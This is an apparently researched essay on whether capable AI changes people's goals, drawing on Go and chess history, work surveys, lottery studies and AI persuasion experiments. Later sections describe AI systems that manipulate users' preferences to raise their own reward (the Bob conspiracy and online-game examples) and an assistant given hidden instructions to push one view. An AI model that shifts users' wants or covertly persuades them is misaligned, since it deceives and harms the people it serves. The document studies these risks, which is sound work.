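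He may have had other reasons too. According to The Next Web's *World champion Go player retires* (2019), Lee did not deny that a dispute with the Korea Baduk Association over membership fees had influenced him. Five years later he gave the explanation that he could no longer enjoy playing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*, citing the New York Times. That sounds more like a change in a final goal, because people who play for enjoyment want to play for its own sake. But Lee still cares about Go, since he now runs an academy that teaches it to children. He had also first reacted to AlphaGo quite differently, saying in 2016 that it had made him realise he must study Go more.

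Millions of other people have taken up chess even though machines play it better. Chess.com reached one million members in 2010 and ten million in 2014, according to its *Chess Stats* page. Averre (2026), in *Chess is booming*, reports 35 million accounts in June 2020 and more than 277 million in November 2026. Many of those accounts are probably idle, so daily use is a better measure. The company's *The Board Report* (2026) gives an average of 9.7 million daily active users in the first quarter of 2026, up 17.7% from a year earlier.

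People mainly play chess against each other, even though they could play a far stronger computer opponent on their phones. *State of Chess* reports that Chess.com's users played just over 23 million games against each other on 17 February 2026, excluding games against bots.

Averre attributes the boom to the pandemic, the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* and smartphones, so it doesn't show that superhuman programs made chess more attractive, but it does show that they haven't put many people off. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, told Averre that even casual fans want to know who the best player is, meaning the best human, and that the World Championship is how they find out. Most chess fans seem to leave machines out of the ranking, so their positional goals have survived, unlike Lee's.

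The figures are much weaker evidence about serious ambition. Anand says the new players play a couple of games a day on their phones and hardly ever buy chess books, and that many have never been inside a chess club. Chess could gain 200 million casual players while fewer talented children set out to become world champion. To find out whether that is happening, researchers would have to ask successive generations of strong young players what they hope to achieve.

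The evidence for Go is weaker. Lee (2024) writes in *8 years later* that the game became even more popular in Korea after his match against AlphaGo, but he gives no figures and was writing on Google's own blog.

### Better and more original moves

We know far more about how professionals have played Go since AlphaGo. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. For each one, they used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to find the best move and estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. They scored the professional's decision as 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so if KataGo's move had a 52% chance of winning and the professional's had 48%, the score was 96.

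Scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also became more original. Shin and colleagues identified the move in each game that first made its sequence differ from every earlier game in their records. That move had been coming later over time because the stock of old games kept growing, but after AlphaGo it suddenly came earlier.

Original moves also became less of a disadvantage. Before superhuman programs, the move that made a game unlike any earlier one scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Once the programs appeared, the gap was about 0.09 points.

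Shin and colleagues found several signs that the improvement came from more than memorising the programs' moves. Quality rose even among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose after move 20, by which time nearly every game has reached a position that neither player can have seen before, and in replies to opponents who had strayed from the program's line.

*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) found a similar improvement in 750,990 moves from 2015 to 2019. Before February 2017, when players could first download a strong program, each human move lowered the chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's choice. Afterwards, that loss fell by about 30%. Younger players improved more than older ones, as Stigler and Becker's theory would predict.

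Neither group of researchers measured what the players wanted. A professional who loved Go as much as ever would study with the program because it was the best teacher available, and so would one who no longer loved the game but needed the prize money. Players who quit, as Lee did, add no more moves to the data. An instrumental goal has clearly changed. Professionals now want to know what a program would play, because that helps them win.

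Lee has mixed feelings about this way of learning. In The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he compares it to looking at the answer sheet. But by March 2026 he was telling an audience at an AI start-up's event that AI could make the game easier to take up, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*.

### Why people want a human across the board

Lee also complained that AlphaGo lacked the rhythm he expected from an opponent, and that playing it was like hitting a tennis ball against a wall. Many people seem to feel something similar about much weaker programs. *Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people who competed against what they believed was a human or a computer, and combined the results of the nine that reported suitable figures.

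Ito measured the difference with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Overall, people responded more strongly to human opponents than to computers, by 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.94). For motivation alone, which includes wanting to win and choosing to play again, the gap was 0.44 (0.22 to 0.65). If motivation follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of people facing a human are more motivated than the average person facing a computer. The gap was 1.09 for how pleasant people's emotions were and 1.23 for how aroused they were, but those estimates come from only three and two studies respectively.

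In many of the experiments, the opponent was a computer in both conditions, and only the label differed. This suggests that people want something from a human opponent that doesn't depend on the moves. They may want to beat a person (a positional goal) or share the game with one (a relational goal), and a better program wouldn't meet either goal.

The results behind the pooled figure vary a lot. One study Ito included had three experiments, two in Japan and one in the United States, in which people chose whether to challenge the same opponent again. The gaps were −0.05, 0.05 and 0.19, and each could have been due to chance. In a later study by the same researchers, the gap was 0.59. Ito warns that with so few studies, each has a large influence on the pooled figure, and that journals may have been less willing to publish studies that found no difference. Only three of the 20 called the opponent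 "AI", and people who are used to talking to AI systems might respond to that word differently.

Two of the 20 studies logged how long and how often people played over several sessions, but neither was among the nine that Ito combined. The combined results compare responses to two kinds of opponent, so they can't show whether anyone's goals have changed. They do help explain why chess players kept their goals when Deep Blue won, since a stronger machine would be a poor substitute for a human rival if players had wanted to compete against people all along.

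### Mathematics, programming and novels

Some mathematicians were outpaced by a colleague well before AI could outpace them. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston recalls his early work on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved theorems so quickly that others began to leave the subject and advise students against entering it, because they thought he was answering all its interesting questions. Thurston thought plenty remained. The people who left doubted they would find anything new in the subject, but presumably they still wanted to make discoveries, since they went on to do so elsewhere. If a machine worked this fast in every field, switching fields would no longer help them.

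Thurston also thought that mathematicians want more than to know which statements are true. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with a huge computer calculation, many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought this was more because they wanted a proof people could understand than because they doubted the theorem. An AI system that proved a theorem would satisfy the outcome goal of having it settled, and one that explained the proof well might satisfy the wish to understand it. But neither could satisfy a mathematician who wanted to work out the proof herself.

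More recent evidence about mathematicians' aims comes mostly from a few people's writing and projects. In February 2026, for example, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own unpublished research, as a test for AI systems. They noted that answering a well-defined question is only one stage of research, because someone has to think of the question first. If machines take over the proving, mathematicians may spend more time choosing questions. This would change the instrumental goals of those who wanted the subject to advance, but it would be a loss for those who loved proving things.

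In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of its own staff based on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers and 53 interviews. One engineer said he had thought he enjoyed writing code, but realised he enjoyed what he got out of it. Another, who had programmed for 25 years, felt that an era was ending because being good at programming was central to his satisfaction at work. AI had changed both engineers' daily work. The first discovered that coding had been an instrumental goal, a means to something else he wanted. The second still had his final goal but fewer chances to pursue it. Since both worked for a company that sells AI, they may be unusually willing to see its benefits.

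Programmers also show how quickly people come to depend on a tool. When METR tried in 2025 and 2026 to repeat an experiment comparing work with and without AI, it struggled to recruit developers. Some of those who took part held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, even though METR was paying them. As with the reader who stopped learning Korean, we can't tell from their refusal to work without AI whether they had become less fond of programming.

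Novelists seem to have lost confidence more than desire. In 2025, researchers at Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain. About half thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 39% said it had already reduced their income. Those who were still writing novels despite these beliefs presumably had reasons other than a secure living, but the survey could not include people who had been discouraged from ever publishing a novel.

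### Boredom after working with AI

Experiments can measure motivation more directly than surveys of a whole profession. Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with 3,562 people, reported in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*. Participants did short office tasks, such as drafting a performance review or thinking of ideas. Some used a chatbot for the first task and others worked alone. Then they did a different task without AI.

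People who used the chatbot did better on the first task, but this didn't help them with the second. When they went back to working alone, their intrinsic motivation (how much they wanted to do the task for its own sake) fell by about 11% on average, and their boredom rose by about 20%. They also felt more in control. People who had worked alone throughout changed much less.

This effect is weak evidence of a change in a final goal, because it appeared within minutes, on tasks that few people had ever cared about. A plain meal can seem dull after a rich one even if the diner's tastes haven't changed. The effect may still look more like a change in a final goal than the other evidence in this section, since psychologists use "intrinsic motivation" for wanting an activity in itself. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the boredom lasted until the next day, or whether people who alternate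 between AI and solo work for years come to like their work less. A novelist who has wanted to write since childhood might react quite differently from someone paid to draft an email.

### What to study

Students choose a subject years before they start work, so their choices depend heavily on what they expect jobs to be like by then. In autumn 2025 the Computing Research Association surveyed computing departments, most of them in the United States, and 62% reported that undergraduate enrolment had fallen. Many people blamed AI, which had become good at the tasks companies give junior programmers. But technology companies had also been hiring fewer graduates for other reasons.

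Even if AI caused the whole decline, students may not have lost interest in computing. Some probably chose it as a means to a good salary and dropped it once that salary seemed less likely. Others may love programming but doubt that anyone will hire them.

An experiment by the economists Matthew Wiswall and Basit Zafar (2015) shows how to separate beliefs from tastes. They asked students at New York University what they expected to earn with different degrees and how likely they were to choose each one, then told them what graduates actually earn. Many students revised their expectations, and some changed their plans as a result, though the information could hardly have changed what they enjoyed. But tastes for particular subjects explained much more of the students' choices than expected earnings did. If that still holds, AI would have to change students' tastes, or their chances of finding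 any work at all, before they abandoned a popular subject.

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than people could. Cherry Sit and colleagues (2020) later surveyed 484 British medical students, and 49% said that AI had made them less likely to consider radiology.

Suppose a student values a career in radiology at 9 if the job survives and 2 if it disappears, and a career in general practice at 6. If she thinks the job has a 90% chance of surviving, radiology is worth 8.3 to her on average, so she chooses it. If an alarming lecture lowers her estimate to 50%, radiology is worth 5.5 and she chooses general practice, even though she values each outcome exactly as before.

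Hinton's forecast has not come true so far. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. A mistaken belief about AI may therefore have led some students to give up a career they wanted. Anyone who looked only at their choices could have concluded that young doctors no longer found radiology interesting.

### Working without needing the money

Researchers can't observe whether people would still want to work if AI made everyone rich, but they can ask people to imagine that world, or they can study people who suddenly receive money.

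In 1955 Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss reported that 80% of 401 employed American men said they would keep working if they inherited enough to live comfortably. Richard Arvey, Itzhak Harpaz and Hui Liao (2004) surveyed 117 lottery winners, whose prizes averaged millions of dollars, and found that most had kept working, especially those who considered work an important part of their lives. But winners who answer such a survey may not be typical.

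Tax records avoid that problem, and they show that winners work somewhat less. In Sweden, David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize, or about $1,100 a year for a $100,000 prize. American winners responded more strongly. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues (2024) estimated that households earned about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of yearly unearned income.

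Regular payments have had modest effects too. In an experiment by Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024), 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. Those who got the larger payment were about 2 percentage points less likely to have a job and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. They used much of the extra time for leisure. They showed more interest in starting a business but were not clearly more likely to have started one. In a smaller German experiment, reported in 2025, just over a hundred single people received €1,200 a month for three years. They worked about 40 hours a week on average, no less than a comparison group.

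Someone who holds the independence claim can accept all of these results. A waiter who works 40 hours for the wage and cuts down to 30 when he no longer needs all of it hasn't changed how he ranks money, leisure and waiting tables. He has more money, so an extra hour's pay is worth less to him. By Hume's test, the hours that people give up were instrumental. The hours they keep are harder to interpret. A Swedish winner can't live on $100,000 for long, and a payment that stops after three years is a poor reason to abandon a career. Only winners of very large prizes tell us much about who wants work for its own sake, and many of them may keep working because they don't know what else to do with their time.

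Income is also only a partial stand-in for AI capability, because a windfall removes the need for a wage but changes nothing else about the job. If a nurse wins the lottery, her patients still need her. The table shows how her position would differ if a machine could do all her work.

| Situation | Does she need a wage? | Do patients need her work? |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse today | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse who wins a large lottery prize | No | Yes |
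| AI can do her job, and she shares in the gains | No | No |
| AI can do her job, and she does not share in the gains | Yes | No |

Lottery studies compare the first two rows. They don't show how many winners went back to work because they liked being needed, and those people would have much less reason to go back in the third row. In the fourth row, AI is just as capable but brings her no money, so studies of windfalls provide no evidence about it. Winners are also surrounded by people who still have jobs, so they might be lonely on a free weekday, but they would have plenty of company if all their friends were free too.

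### What Claude users wished for

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* gives more direct evidence of what people want. For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. It analysed 80,508 interviews from 159 countries in 70 languages. The interviewer asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?"

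Claude then assigned each person to the category that best described what they most wanted.

| Category | Share | What people in it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | To hand over routine tasks and do better or more meaningful work |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | To grow, feel better or change their lives |
| Life management | 13.5% | Help with schedules, planning and mental load |
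| Time freedom | 11.1% | More time for family, friends, hobbies and rest |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Economic security or freedom from money worries |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Progress on problems such as disease and poverty |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | To start and expand businesses |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | To gain knowledge and skills |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | To make art, games, music, films or books |

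The remaining 1% or so did not describe a wish.

The magic wand question is a clever way to study what people want, because it removes most of the limits on what they can get. But it is only about what AI would do, so someone who most wants to make peace with his brother might not think to mention it.

Many people began by talking about productivity. When the interviewer asked what it would make possible for them, their answers often shifted away from work. Some who had wanted AI to deal with their emails turned out to want more time with their families. One office worker in Colombia said that AI had let her cook with her mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. Anthropic does not report how many people's answers shifted this way.

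The follow-up question led these people from an instrumental goal to something closer to a final one, but their goals did not change during the interview. They had presumably wanted time with their families long before AI existed. Interpreted this way, the interviews support the independence claim. But the question also assumed that people had a deeper hope, and a person who enjoys emptying his inbox, or wants to be promoted ahead of a colleague, may prefer to tell an interviewer about his children. Some people may have worked out an answer on the spot, much as Slovic thinks people construct preferences when they have to express them.

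A few did describe a change in themselves. A man in Chile who had owned a butcher's shop for more than 20 years started a business with AI's help. He said money had motivated him at first, but he now wanted to see the business work and help people. If his account is accurate, he has acquired a final goal, though people have often come to love work they began for the money. A French software engineer who makes games said he had had to reduce his ambitions before AI. AI mainly changed what he believed he could finish. Someone in Colombia who used to be admired for writing well in Spanish now asked why anyone should waste time on it. This person may have stopped loving writing, or may have recognized that good writing no longer earns much admiration.

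Anthropic also found that people in Africa, South Asia and Latin America were more likely than others to want help starting a business, while people in North America and Oceania were especially keen on help managing their lives. Someone who lacks capital and someone who lacks free time may both want security and time with the people they love, and differ only in the obstacles they face. They may instead have different priorities, but the interviews can't settle which is true because each person was sorted into a single category.

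There are good reasons not to generalise from these results. The interviewees were active users who had found Claude worth keeping and volunteered to talk about AI. A different classification method, or human readers, might have sorted them differently. Most importantly, Anthropic interviewed them only once, so nobody knows what they would have wished for in 2020.

A representative sample of Americans was warier. In a survey of 51,993 people in November and December 2025, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, while having AI stand in for human company ranked last (Anthropic, 2026). For most work tasks, a majority wanted no AI involvement in their own jobs. People were more willing to accept AI for the tasks they thought it did best, as we would expect if they see it as a means to getting the work done. Yet even for research and data analysis, nearly half wanted none.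 Some may value doing the work themselves, and others may be protecting their jobs, since 64% of Americans worried about job losses.

Anthropic plans to repeat this survey regularly as models improve. But the survey is about what people hope AI will do, so their answers could change just because they come to believe AI can do more.

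## Does using capable AI change what people want?

If chess programs and coding assistants affected people's goals, they did so by being good at things people cared about. An AI system can also influence people more directly, by talking to them. It might change their beliefs, attitudes or final goals, and these changes have very different consequences for the independence claim.

Suppose a voter supports rent control because she wants her neighbours to be able to stay in their homes. A chatbot convinces her that rent control makes landlords sell their properties. She now opposes rent control, so both her belief and her attitude have changed, but she still wants her neighbours to be able to stay. By Hume's test, her support for rent control was instrumental, because it ended when she stopped believing that the policy worked. The chatbot would have changed a final goal only if she had come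 to care less about her neighbours.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes mental states that describe the world from those that aim to bring something about. Attitudes to policies are hard to interpret because they depend on both.

AI can change people's beliefs. Thomas Costello and two colleagues found in 2024 that short conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. But someone who stops believing that the moon landings were faked may still want the same things as before.

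### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while the others had an assistant, powered by OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society when helping one group, and that it is bad when helping the other. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for a new one or ignore it.

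The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts, as rated by 500 judges. It also shifted the writers' own answers to a later survey question about whether social media is good for society. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask this question straight after the writing task, so that people would be less likely to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

The survey matters because a post written with AI is poor evidence of what its author thinks. Someone in a hurry may accept a sentence she only half agrees with. In the five studies of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about their political opinions with and without help from a leading AI model. The AI's help distorted how others perceived those opinions. If everyone wrote this way, public opinion could seem to have shifted even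 though hardly anyone had changed their mind.

The survey by Jakesch and colleagues asked mainly about what social media does, so the answers are closer to beliefs than to wants, though a question about whether the government should regulate social media companies came nearer to a want. They surveyed people only once, so nobody knows how long the shift in answers lasted. They also chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views, and made the assistant strongly one-sided to see how much influence was possible. An ordinary assistant would probably affect any one post less, but people might use it every day for years.

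### Does a bigger model persuade better?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

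Larger models tended to be more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.59 percentage points to a model's effect. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.50 points because OpenAI had refined them differently after their initial training. By the estimated trend, a developer would need more than a hundred times the computing power to gain as much from size alone.

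Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They built a second model to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This added 2.32 points on average to the effect of two freely available Llama models. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The method added much less to the effect of commercial models, about 0.63 points.

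Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.34 points to 10.60. Giving it information about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 points, although many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting personal details.

A model's influence grows with its scale, but training and instructions can matter more. Capability still matters, since a model that has learned to persuade has become more capable at that task. But a developer doesn't need a generally capable system to change people's attitudes, and a highly capable system that wasn't trained to persuade might change them less than a mediocre one that was. The newest models in these experiments date from early 2025, so the trend may not hold for later ones.

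### Champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled humans. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were typing to a human or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The researchers offered the best persuaders prizes of up to £1,000.

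| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what that AI would have said at any point in their own conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

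AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to do it, while unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they persuaded people.

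This is some evidence that AI changed people's beliefs about means. Someone who hears 37 claims about what a policy would do may well change her mind about the policy without changing what she wants from it. Human persuaders were no more persuasive when they relied more on stories, listening or the other person's values than when they relied on facts. But a long list of claims may also persuade people because it makes a case look strong, or because one item reminds them of something they had neglected. The researchers did not ask what people ultimately cared about, so they could not have detected whether that changed.

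Some of the new beliefs were false. People could barely tell when their partner was making false claims, and those claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. So the voter who gave up on rent control may have kept her goal but adopted a worse way of pursuing it.

### From agreeing to giving

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Donating is better evidence of what people want than ticking a box, because they have to give up other things the money could buy. People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than those who had chatted about an unrelated topic, and people who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more.

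The extra giving could still come from new beliefs. The researchers had told the AI system to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Suppose a woman values providing a child's meal as much as keeping 60 pence. If she thinks £1 pays for one meal, she will keep her £1. If she learns that it pays for two, giving is worth £1.20 to her, so she will donate even though she cares about hungry children no more than before.

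The effects also faded. In September 2026, 2,782 people from Hackenburg and colleagues' first three experiments rated their attitudes again, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, people received another £1, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

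People usually keep their basic values for years. The effects of one conversation faded, which is a reason to doubt that it gave many people new final goals. Regular use could be different, but nobody has tested whether the effects build up in someone who talks to the same system every evening.

Regular use of AI may change what people want more by making activities easier than by persuading them. According to Franklin and colleagues, people tend to prefer activities they find easier, and new behaviour often comes before a new preference for it. A woman who starts composing songs because an AI system makes it easy might come to love composing, even though the system never recommended it. A 15-minute experiment is too short to detect this kind of change.

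A better experiment would randomly assign some people to use AI heavily for a year. The researchers would then tell everyone the same facts about what various charities achieve, and ask them to divide a sum of money between children abroad, their own town and themselves. If the heavy users divided it differently from the others despite having the same beliefs and options, AI would probably have changed how they ranked these goals. None of the experiments described here used this design.

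### When the system can change the score

Engineers often build AI systems on the assumption that what people want stays fixed. They model a task as a Markov decision process, in which a system repeatedly chooses an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the result. The system searches for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. If the score is meant to represent what a person wants, using a single reward function implies that she always wants the same things.

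Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. They define a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, as

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of states that the world can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states that the person can be in. A cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how she judges what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
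- A is the set of actions that the AI system can take.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the world and the person will next be in states sₜ₊₁ and θₜ₊₁, if they are now in sₜ and θₜ and the system takes action aₜ.
- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score that the person would give this step if her cognitive state were θ.

The system's action can therefore change both the world and the person who judges it. Since θ includes beliefs as well as preferences, the model covers both a voter who learns something about rent control and one who stops caring about her neighbours.

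In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, so he scores it at −100. Once converted, he scores each further showing at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, it will convert him whenever it plans three or more steps ahead. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Altman's complaint about social media feeds is about systems of this kind.

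### Serve his wants or shift them?

An example shows how greater capability could lead an AI system to change what someone wants. Suppose an AI assistant plans a man's free time for three months. He likes cooking for his friends, and each month the assistant helps him do this is worth 5 to him. The assistant could instead try to get him hooked on an online game. He would find the first month of this annoying and score it at 2. If it worked, he would score each later month at 9 by his new wants. If it failed, the assistant would go back to helping him cook.

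| What the assistant does | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps him cook | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Tries to shift his wants and fails | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Tries and succeeds, judged by his wants at the time | 2 | 9 | 9 | 20 |
| Tries and succeeds, judged by his original wants | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Let p be the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the assistant maximises his scores at the time, it expects a total of 20p + 12(1 − p), or 12 + 8p, from trying. This is more than the 15 from cooking when p is above 0.375. An assistant with a 30% chance of success expects 14.4, so it helps him cook. A more capable assistant with the same objective and a 50% chance expects 16, so it tries to hook him. By his original wants, that attempt is worth only 8 on average, about half as much as cooking.

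The threshold depends on how far ahead the assistant plans. If it plans two months ahead, it would need a 75% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. If it plans ten months ahead, a little more than 8% would be enough. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases in which the change is permanent. If the person would eventually be more satisfied on average with the new wants than she could ever be with the old ones, a system that plans far enough ahead and maximises her satisfaction, judged by what she wants at the time, will try to change her wants.

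How long the change lasts also matters. If the man lost interest in the game after a month and returned to cooking, a successful attempt would be worth only 16, and the assistant would need a 75% chance of success instead of 37.5%. If changes in what people want fade as quickly as the attitude changes Hackenburg and colleagues measured, systems will gain less by causing them.

More capable systems may also get better at serving the wants people already have. Suppose the assistant became so helpful in the kitchen that each month of helping him cook was worth 8, or 24 over three months. Trying to shift his wants would be worth at most 20, so the assistant would not try, however persuasive it was. Greater capability therefore makes a system more likely to change people's wants only if it raises the value of changing them by more than it raises the value of serving them.

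### Eight objectives, none of them satisfactory

One remedy is to judge everything the assistant does by what the man wanted when it arrived. The assistant would then never try to hook him on the game. But if he was already hooked by then, it would try to keep him that way, even if he later grew tired of the game. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

An AI that judges by a person's original wants can also make him miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

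Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI system, each based on a different idea of what it means to serve someone whose wants can change.

| Objective | Wants that the system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Encourages the system to make her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores any earlier objections to being changed |
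| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Can lock in her wants or leave her miserable later |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Can't help her improve on them, and may still push her away from them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Still permits quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
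| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it can still change her wants |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

ParetoUD is their own proposal for allowing only influence that is clearly good. The system may follow a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as having no system. Among the policies that pass this test, it must pick one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing, because unconverted Bob objects to any conversion.

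So each objective either permits influence that people would not want or is too cautious to be much use. Carroll and colleagues use tiny, invented worlds as examples, which show that an objective can fail but not how often it would fail in practice. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage without a theory when they help friends whose wants are changing.

### A teacher with the same numbers

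The story of the online game sounds sinister, but the same numbers could describe a good teacher's influence on a pupil. A boy who wants to play football all day might rate his first month of reading lessons at only 2. If he came to love books, he would rate each later month at 9, though his younger self would have rated it at 1. Most people would think the teacher had done him a favour. Carroll and colleagues accept that changing the story but not the mathematics can make the same influence seem desirable.

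A general objection to worrying about AI's influence is that parents, friends and doctors also influence what people want, often deliberately. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) mention moral education, which Aristotle thought should shape desires through habit, and public health campaigns that try to make people dislike smoking. If all advice and education influence people, a rule against influence would forbid most of what makes an adviser or teacher useful.

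The objection shows that influence isn't wrong in itself, but some kinds may still be unacceptable. One test, which Franklin and colleagues take from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is whether the influence engages a person's capacity for reflective choice. They also use Colburn's idea that people should be able to understand why they have a preference. The boy can say that his teacher got him interested in books, but a writer whose assistant was secretly instructed to praise social media can't correctly explain her new opinion, because she doesn't know about the instructions.

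Franklin and colleagues add that people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may wish she didn't want cigarettes. She may also care how she changes, and welcome therapy but not subliminal messages. On this view, influence is more legitimate if it gives her wants she would like to have, by a method she accepts.

It is less clear when to ask for her approval. Converted Bob is delighted that the system converted him, so approval afterwards is too easy to get, but requiring it beforehand is too demanding, since the boy would have refused to learn to read. Some philosophers would ask instead what the person would want if she were fully informed. Colburn's test avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on whether she can understand the change, not whether she likes it. But it isn't sufficient either, since someone could fully understand how a game had hooked her.

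AI also differs from a teacher in scale. A child has many teachers, who disagree with each other and with her parents, but millions of people may talk to one company's model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company can decide which positions the model will argue for. Even if each conversation were as innocent as a lesson, it could be a problem for a few companies to have so much influence.

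### Governing how wants develop

Several proposals from 2026 accept that AI will influence wants and ask how to manage this. Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values. They argue that developers should consider how a system affects all four over time, as well as whether it satisfies the preferences someone has today. In their view, the changes it causes should

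- keep the person's values coherent,
- be ones that she endorses on reflection,
- rest on good evidence,
- stay within limits that prevent manipulation, and
- leave her better able to act when the future is uncertain.

A system that won people over with many false claims would fail these criteria. The criteria can also conflict, and someone would then have to decide which matters more. For example, a woman who leaves a strict religion after long discussions with a chatbot may endorse the change and have good evidence for it, but have less coherent values for years afterwards.

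Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, considers how AI's influence on people's wants would affect economics after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most economically valuable mental work. Economists often treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them. But a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. If the assistant helped create the man's enthusiasm for his online game, that enthusiasm would be poor evidence that the assistant had benefited him.

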